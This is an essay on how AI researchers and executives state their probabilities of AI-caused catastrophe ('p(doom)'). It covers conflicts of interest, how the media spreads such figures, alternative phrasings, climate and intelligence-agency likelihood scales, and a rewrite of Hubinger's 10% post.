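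Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% can keep building AI without contradicting himself if, like Omar, he would accept a risk that large. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for AI's benefits a "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

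He also thinks it matters who accepts the risk. Giving every person a veto would stop almost any large project, so he asks instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Voters' need to understand the risk strengthens the public's right to know a speaker's estimate when the speaker is helping to build the technology. A colleague who privately puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, builds the same models and says nothing treats the public worse than Hubinger does.

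People would expect Boeing's head of safety to refuse to approve an aircraft she thought that dangerous. They might not want her to resign, because her successor could be less worried. The US government would also have to certify the aircraft before it could carry passengers, whereas no agency has to approve a superintelligence. Another difference is that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, so the bridge in Häggström's analogy is still some way off. The public needs to know who at Anthropic can stop a dangerous project and what evidence would make them do it.

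Hubinger's best answer is that he reduces the danger from inside Anthropic. This justifies staying only if his work lowers the risk by more than his presence raises it, for instance by improving the reputation of a company that is racing. Suppose his team's research cuts the probability of extinction by half a percentage point. If the research's reputation helps Anthropic speed up the race and adds 0.2 points, his staying saves 24 million lives on average. If it adds 0.8 points, his staying causes 24 million deaths on average. Nobody can measure either effect, but a company can show how seriously it takes safety work by the resources it gives it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Some safety research needs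 little computing, so the share of effort may be higher, but 6% is hard to reconcile with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

The same answer would have been much weaker from Coxon. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and if the danger was as he described it, he had good reason to leave.

Companies more often reply that someone else would build superintelligence anyway. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. To justify this, they would need to show that rivals would build it about as soon without them, and that it would be safer for Anthropic to build it first. The industry's history is discouraging. Häggström recounts that the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each group had a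 reason to think it would be the responsible one, and the result was four competing companies instead of one. Coxon also told Axios that people in the industry sometimes exaggerate the threat from China or rivals as an excuse to go faster.

A company that truly feels forced to race should be trying to end the race. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, says such a company should be begging world leaders to end it. Amodei moved some way towards this in September, when he called for the industry to slow down together, though Anthropic released a new model ten days later. The release wasn't hypocritical if slowing down alone would achieve nothing, but then he owes the public an account of what he is doing to get other companies to slow down too.

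Even a speaker with no good answer may be right about the risk. A doctor who smokes can correctly tell her patients that smoking causes cancer. Her habit may make them wonder whether she means it, but it doesn't change their risk from smoking.

### Very low figures

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, appears in lists of p(doom)s at 0%. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is not alive and doesn't want anything. He also divided people who call for regulation into two groups, named after the supporters of America's ban on alcohol: "Baptists", who sincerely believe in regulation, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. He counted people paid to warn about AI as bootleggers. By that test Andreessen is also a bootlegger, because strict regulation could cost his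 firm a lot of money.

LeCun gave his figure of below 0.01% while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta was then releasing its models for anyone to download, a policy that is easier to defend if AI is harmless. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a dinner in 2014 at which Zuckerberg, supported by LeCun and other researchers, tried to persuade Musk to stop warning about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. This doesn't show that LeCun was insincere, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't show that Hubinger was.

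Low figures also need support. If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, someone who gives each a 10% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.01%. LeCun's figure is lower still, so he would have to give these steps less than 10% on average, while Carlsmith gave none of them less than 40%. LeCun may have good reasons, and he has often argued that language models will never lead to superintelligence. But he should set out his reasons step by step, as a worried speaker should, and say who employs him. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is listed at 0% in the table on Sizzltek Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's. Taken literally, 0% would mean that no evidence could change his mind, so it is probably a rounded figure or a way of dismissing the question.

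### Which figures people hear

Suppose 100 researchers each have a p(doom), with 80 estimates between 1% and 20%, ten below 0.1% and ten above 80%. If reporters quote each person at the extremes ten times as often as each of the others, 71% of the figures the public hears will come from the 20 most extreme people. An editor planning a debate likewise has good reason to invite one guest from each end. Resignations also make worried employees more visible than their colleagues. Axios counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025, but employees who aren't worried have no reason to announce that they are staying.

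The figure that spread furthest in September 2026 was Hubinger's 10%. Yampolskiy's far higher figure, 99.999999%, had caused much less alarm, though he had been stating it for years. Hubinger's was probably more startling because of where he worked, so a speaker's job can affect how widely a figure spreads as well as how much people should trust it.

People can also use their numbers to signal an identity. Talking Points Memo imagines AI researchers introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", with someone choosing 27% just to stand out. A researcher whose friends are worried may feel foolish saying 0.1%, as might a partner at Andreessen's firm saying 20%. This pressure to fit in can't be overwhelming, since the wiki's table lists Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, at 0–10% and Paul Crowley, a computer scientist there, above 80%. They have the same employer and much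 the same financial interest in its success, so neither factor can explain why their figures differ so much.

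## Choosing the form of words, or declining to give a number

A researcher can answer the p(doom) question without giving a percentage. Maya, the hypothetical researcher, thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will build superintelligence within ten years and that everyone will die as a result. She could express all or part of that view in at least nine ways.

| Form | What Maya might say | What it conveys | What it hides | How it fails |
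|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | "10%" | Roughly how worried she is | How unsure she is | People take it for a measurement |
| Range | "Between 2% and 30%" | That she is unsure | Where in the range she leans | Reporters quote one end |
| Order of magnitude | "Nearer one in ten than one in a hundred" | The rough size of the risk | Small changes of mind | People hear only "one in ten" |
| Conditional | "If someone builds superintelligence by 2036, 20%" | What the danger depends on | How likely the condition is | Reporters drop the "if" |
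| Comparison | "It worries me more than nuclear war" | How she ranks the risk | The size of either risk | The audience thinks nuclear war very unlikely |
| Spread of expert opinion | "Half the researchers surveyed said 10% or more" | That other people worry too | Her own view | A poll of guesses sounds like a finding |
| Smaller harm | "30% that AI blacks out a country by 2030" | Something anyone can check | Whether worse would follow | People treat a blackout as proof of doom |
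| Warning without a number | "It could kill everyone, and nobody knows how to control it" | The danger and the reason for it | Whether she means one in a million or one in two | Each listener supplies a different number |
| Refusal with reasons | "I have no figure I could defend, because nothing like this has happened" | The limits of her knowledge | Whether she is worried | It sounds like reassurance |

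### Figures, ranges and orders of magnitude

A single figure is the easiest answer to remember, compare and revise, but also the easiest to attack. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that this figure rested on neither science nor research, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview Hinton gave the Guardian. Hinton more or less agrees, calling the figure more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. The same article reports that Huang puts the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%, which no science supports either.

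A range shows that the speaker is uncertain, but listeners may not know what the range represents. Maya's "between 2% and 30%" could describe her own indecision or the views of colleagues she respects. She can prevent the confusion by explaining that her estimate is 2% if superintelligence turns out to be easy to control and 30% if it turns out to be hard.

Leike's range of 10% to 90% rules out very little, and widening it much further would give Hinton's joke answer of 2023, 0 to 100%. An editor who wanted a single figure could report the midpoint, 50%, even though Leike never gave that number.

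An order-of-magnitude estimate is more useful than it sounds. In the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, a sceptic argued that p(doom) estimates could easily be ten times too high or too low, so a guess of 10% might mean anything from 1% to 100%. Someone replied that the range is about 1% to 50%. That range comes from applying the factor of ten to the odds instead of the percentage. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times longer are 1 to 90, or 1.1%, and odds ten times shorter are 10 to 9, or 53%.

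The sceptic still found this uninformative. It probably is for planning a budget, but it rules out both LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. A voter can also learn from it the most important thing about Maya's view, which is that she means something like one in ten and not one in a million.

### What the danger depends on

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of rapid progress leading to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. A footnote put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called the figures subjective and "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". The warning that Axios quoted from the statement in September did not include the figures.

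This is close to a model answer because the sentence names the outcome, and its footnote gives two periods and specifies what kind of number the estimate is. Christiano also called the estimate "all-things-considered", which normally means the speaker has already allowed for other people's views.

The figures also give some idea of how likely he thinks people are to build superintelligence without more robust alignment, which his conditional warning left open. If they do, he seems to give loss of control at least a 50% chance. So if the whole 15% came by this route, he would have to think there was roughly a 15% to 30% chance of someone building such a system within three years, an estimate Nora and Omar could use. The first commenter under the statement asked what "superintelligence" means, and a conditional warning is hard to use if readers can't tell when its condition has been met.

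Putting the numbers in a footnote had a drawback, because Axios printed the warning without them and its readers couldn't know they existed. But it also put the argument first, and nobody could have turned "4%" into a headline without finding the disclaimer beside it.

Dario Amodei gave a conditional answer that month, telling CBS News that he thinks the probability of something bad happening is "very low" if people build AI in the right way and "very high" if they build it in the wrong way. Hinton made a similar contrast on *Newsnight*. In Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he describes two possible futures, a very good one in which people learn to handle the dangers in time and a very bad one in which they don't.

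Both answers make it clear to the public that the outcome depends on what people do, which a bare percentage doesn't show. But neither man said which way things were going. Suppose Amodei's "very low" means 2% and his "very high" means 80%. His earlier figure of 25% would then imply a 29% chance that people will build AI in the wrong way. If "very high" means only 50%, the chance is 48%. A listener who wants to know whether the industry is behaving well would find those two percentages very different.

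"The right way" could also mean whichever way turns out well, and then the statement would be true whatever happened. Christiano's condition is better because outsiders can at least argue about whether alignment has become more robust. A speaker could instead name a condition that outsiders can observe. Maya might say, "I'd put the chance of extinction at 30% if companies build superintelligence before independent testers can show it is under control, and at 2% if they wait. I think it's about even whether they'll wait." Her overall estimate would then be 16%, and a regulator could see that getting companies to wait would lower it.

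### Borrowing from other risks and other people

In May 2023 Hinton, Amodei, Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". People with very different p(doom)s could sign it because it ranks priorities without giving a probability. Someone at 1% and someone at 50% might both want governments to treat the risk from AI like the risk of nuclear war, but would probably disagree about whether to ban AI.

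A comparison can also make a guess sound like a statistic. About one American in a hundred eventually dies in a road accident, so a researcher with a p(doom) of 1% could say that AI is as likely to kill everyone as a road accident is to kill any given American. The road figure comes from counting deaths, and a listener could easily think the AI figure does too. Hinton made a more careful comparison with a car in his Guardian interview, as 凤凰网 reports it. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over, and that he gave a number to show that the risk is serious, though people don't know how serious.

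Reporting what other experts think suits a civil servant or a journalist better than a researcher. If someone asks Maya for her view and she answers only with survey results, she has avoided the question. She can reasonably give both, for example by saying that she puts the probability at 10%, that many researchers put it much lower, and that all these figures are guesses.

Hinton has also forecast a smaller harm. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, he told the Guardian that a "Chernobyl-type event" would happen in late 2026 or in 2027, meaning an AI attack that causes a massive power cut or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He gave no probability, but by January 2028 anyone will be able to see whether it has happened.

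If it has, that will support his general picture of AI without confirming his figure for extinction. It might even be a reason to lower that figure, because he thinks such a shock could get people's attention. If nothing like it has happened, he should publicly admit that he was wrong about this.

### Warning without a number, and refusing

Gold wants people who work at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the "made-up probability". That works well for a speaker who can say something specific. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence would have been alarming without any percentage. But "could kill everyone" is compatible with almost any probability. A speaker who doesn't think in numbers can narrow it by saying what she thinks the danger justifies, for example "I'm worried enough to want these companies to stop." Such a statement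 reflects her view of the benefits as well as the risk.

A speaker can honestly refuse to give a number if she has no estimate, or trusts her estimate too little to act on it. She should still say whether she is worried. If the head of a laboratory says "I don't do p(doom)", viewers may think he considers the danger silly, when he may be too frightened to put a number on it.

On *Newsnight*, Hinton gave the best reason for refusing to give a number when he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. But he had just called 10% a reasonable estimate. The two statements are consistent, because a person can be unable to calculate a risk and still think that 1% is too low. The estimate spread further than the caveat. The programme's own post on X, which appears in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), opens with Derbyshire repeating the figure and Hinton saying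 "Yes".

He could have said "Yes, as a guess". When an interviewer repeats a number without its caveat, she shows which part of the answer she will remember, and the speaker has one more chance to repeat the caveat.

Hinton told the Guardian in October that he isn't predicting anything and only wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. This is candid, but it makes his 10% harder to interpret. He may believe the probability is 10%, or he may have chosen the figure because it sounds serious, in which case it is a warning rather than an estimate and Huang's complaint is a good one. Hinton could test himself by asking whether he would say 40% if people found 10% reassuring and 40% alarming. If he would, he should stop using numbers.

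### Two professional practices

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also have to describe uncertain dangers to people who can't check their work, and both have written rules for it. The UN climate panel's rules, set out in a 2010 guidance note by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, separate how likely something is from how well anyone knows it, a distinction that a bare "10%" leaves out.

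A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", without a fixed formula. They add a likelihood, such as "very likely", only if they can also quantify the uncertainty from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. If they give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers may assume that confidence is high. Authors should include low-confidence findings only on subjects of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

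American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current text dates from 2015. An analyst describes how good her sources are and separates what they reported from what she has assumed. She picks a phrase for the likelihood from a list of seven, each with a range of percentages. If she also states her confidence in the judgment, she must do so in a separate sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" could leave a reader thinking an attack is likely. "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one source" is much harder to misread. She should explain where the uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. She should also say whether the agency's judgment has changed since its last report.

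| Climate panel | Chance | US intelligence | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

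The climate panel's ranges overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", while each intelligence range starts where the previous one ends. A 15% chance is "unlikely" on the climate scale but "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale.

Like Kent's phrases, these would be a bad way to state a p(doom), and the speaker needs numbers instead. On the intelligence scale, Christiano's 15% becomes "AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophic loss of control within three years", which few people would take as a warning. The scale also goes no lower than 1%, but differences below that matter for extinction, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000.

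The separation of likelihood from confidence does carry over. Under the climate panel's rules, the evidence for any p(doom) would count as limited and the agreement as low, so a team would have to report low or very low confidence and might well decide not to give a likelihood at all. But extinction is plainly a subject of major concern, so the team could still report the danger as long as it gave its reasons. Hubinger could express both likelihood and confidence in everyday language by saying "over 10%, but I'm very unsure". He should avoid the phrase "low confidence", which many people would take to mean that the danger is low.

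The intelligence directive's rule about separate sentences would backfire on social media. The rule is written for a minister who will read both sentences, but people on social media may miss the second, as they did with Hubinger's second post. Someone speaking in public should put the doubt and the number in the same clause. "My guess is over 10%" does this without causing the confusion the directive is meant to prevent.

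Neither practice gives individual speakers what they lack most, which is the backing of a group. The climate panel's writing teams argue over each finding and then answer outside reviewers, and an intelligence agency takes responsibility for its analysts' judgments. Hubinger, speaking for himself, has no team whose agreement he can measure.

### Whether to drop the term

*Stop talking about p(doom)* proposes that people who worry about AI give up the term, partly because it has so many meanings. Its more interesting argument is that the term makes it harder to persuade people. Most people find it strange to put a probability on a belief, and many find it strange to think that AI could kill everyone. Someone who hears both ideas at once can reject them together, and then the conversation is about whether personal probabilities mean anything. People who warned about nuclear war and climate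 change also made estimates, but mostly kept them to academic settings.

The writer would rather get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. A general audience should be told about the risk in ordinary language, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". Coxon used almost the same phrase in his resignation post, gave no number, and reached far more people than Hubinger did. His resignation was news in itself, so the wording can't explain all of his reach, but he clearly didn't need a percentage to reach a large audience.

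One reader replied that calling AI "risky" invites the answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive. He thought the speaker could counter this only by discussing how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The writer answered that the opponent would then have brought up probability, so the speaker wouldn't seem odd for mentioning it. That is fair, but it means the speaker needs to have her number ready.

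The same reader doubted that dropping the term would stop people from dismissing believers as a tribe, because the belief that AI may kill everyone sets them apart far more clearly than the jargon does. The writer thinks people react to labels more than to ideas, and cites donors who choose effective charities but don't want to be called effective altruists.

Another commenter imagined Alice, who puts p(doom) at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5%. Both think humans will very probably lose power to AI, and neither is particularly worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice calls losing power "doom", while Bob considers it an acceptable sacrifice. They appear to disagree about the facts when they disagree about what matters, and they might never discover this if they argued about their percentages.

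The post makes a good case against the word "doom" and a weaker one against probabilities. Its writer is happy to use probabilities with people who understand them, as long as the speaker defines the event. Alice and Bob would have no problem if each gave two numbers, one for losing power and one for extinction.

### What the forecast is for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026), an economist who writes for the general public, asks what anyone hopes to achieve by making these forecasts. Harford points out that people often predict things for reasons that have little to do with being right, such as making small talk, getting attention or building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that had come true.

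Harford also retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't thought about whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. A correct p(doom) could be just as unhelpful, because a minister who knew that the risk was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to inspect laboratories, limit data centres or negotiate with China.

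Harford doubts that trading p(doom)s is a good way to start serious conversations about AI, and he worries that the subject distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. He is right when people trade the numbers as a party game. But trying to get attention is sometimes justified, as with a fire alarm, and Hubinger's post did start serious conversations, if clumsily.

Asking what the number is for also helps a speaker choose the form of an answer. A voter deciding about a treaty needs to know how it would change the risk, so Maya should give her both estimates, 2% with a treaty and 12% without one. A colleague looking for flaws in Maya's reasoning needs to see each step. An investor asking whether AI could bring down the power grid needs a forecast of that, and Maya's p(doom) wouldn't help him. If Maya can't think of anything the person asking could do with the number, a plain warning or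 a refusal will probably serve that person just as well.

### Hubinger's sentence, rewritten

In his original post, which Maxwell reprints in full, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The versions below use only what he said in his first two posts. Square brackets mark what he left out or left unclear and would have to fill in himself.

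For a post on X:

> Speaking for myself and not for Anthropic, I think there is an over 10% chance that AI [will kill / will be able to kill] everyone by September 2036. I mean future superintelligence, not today's models, and Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. The figure is [a guess / a calculation] based mainly on [reason].

In the original, Hubinger wrote about what "we" believe just before giving his figure, which made a personal estimate sound like the company's. "Not Anthropic's" makes clear whose estimate it is, and it comes first because people skim. The date replaces "the next decade", which will mean a different period to anyone who finds the post in 2029. In the first bracket, he has to choose between two readings of "could". He says in the same post that he isn't worried about today's models, so readers don't have to find a second post to learn that. The exclamation mark,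 which Harford found "maniacally cheery", is gone. With the shorter options filled in, the text leaves about 50 of the 280 characters that X allows most users, which is enough to name a reason but not to defend it, so he would need to link to something longer.

For a broadcast interview:

> I personally think there's more than a one-in-ten chance of AI [killing everyone] in the next ten years, though that's [a guess]. I mean AI far more capable than we are, not the systems people use now, and my company doesn't yet have a plan for making it safe. I'd lower that figure if [evidence].

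Here he states his doubt in the middle of the sentence that gives the number, so an editor can't easily cut it. "One in ten" is easier to understand by ear than a percentage, and viewers don't have to know what alignment or superintelligence means. "My company" reminds viewers whom he works for. The last sentence gives the interviewer a better follow-up question than "Did you just say 10%?", and if she asks that anyway, he can say "Yes, but it's a guess".

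For a class of 17-year-olds:

> I work on making AI safe. I think the risk from the AI you use today is low. I'm worried about much more powerful AI that nobody has built yet. It could kill people, possibly everyone, and my company doesn't have a plan yet for making it safe. [Another researcher] thinks that's much less likely, because [reason]. People are trying to prevent it by [action]. I have a number for how likely I think it is, and I'll tell you if you'd like to know how I got it.

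The speaker reassures the students before he describes the danger, since some of them will have used a chatbot that morning. He mentions a researcher who disagrees with him, which shows them that they are hearing one side of an argument. He doesn't give his number until someone asks, and then he should give the same figure he would give a reporter, with the period it covers and his reasons. If he gave the class a lower figure, a student could find the real one on her phone in a few seconds.

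### After the answer

A speaker still has duties after the interview, because errors spread quickly into languages he may not read. Two days after Hubinger's post, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) attributed Hubinger's "over 10%" to Coxon and described Coxon as a leading safety researcher, which is closer to Hubinger's job. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* made the smaller mistake of joining Hubinger's two sentences into one and putting it in quotation marks, though it then quoted what he had written.

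Nobody can correct all of these errors. Hubinger could keep one public page with the exact wording, its date and any later changes, and send it to the outlets with the largest audiences. He should be as quick to correct an error that makes him look moderate as one that makes him look hysterical. Coxon also has a role, since he is best placed to say that the 10% isn't his.

A probability given for a fixed period also goes out of date. Christiano's "next year" ends on 9 September 2027, and anyone who quotes his 4% after that without the date will be misreporting him. If the year passes safely and he learns nothing else from it, his own numbers imply a risk of about 11.5% for the following two years ((15% − 4%) ÷ 96%). He may well learn a great deal in a year, so he should replace or withdraw the old figure.

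A speaker's view can change even when his number doesn't. Hinton said on *Newsnight* that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. In 2024 the Guardian reported his 10% to 20% as a risk over three decades. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, so his estimate of the annual risk may have tripled while his headline figure stayed the same. He was open about the shorter period, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes that he didn't explain it. Without an explanation, listeners can't tell whether he had seen new evidence or had simply become more frightened.

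Christiano handled this better. He wrote that he "now" believed the risk was acute, citing the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. Intelligence analysts have to do something similar whenever a judgment changes, and it takes only a sentence or two. Maya might write: "In 2026 I said there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2036. I now say 4%, because a treaty has stopped the largest projects." If her real reason is that most of her friends have lowered their figures, she should say so, so that nobody counts hers as an independent opinion. And if she announced the 10% on television, she should give the 4% similar prominence.
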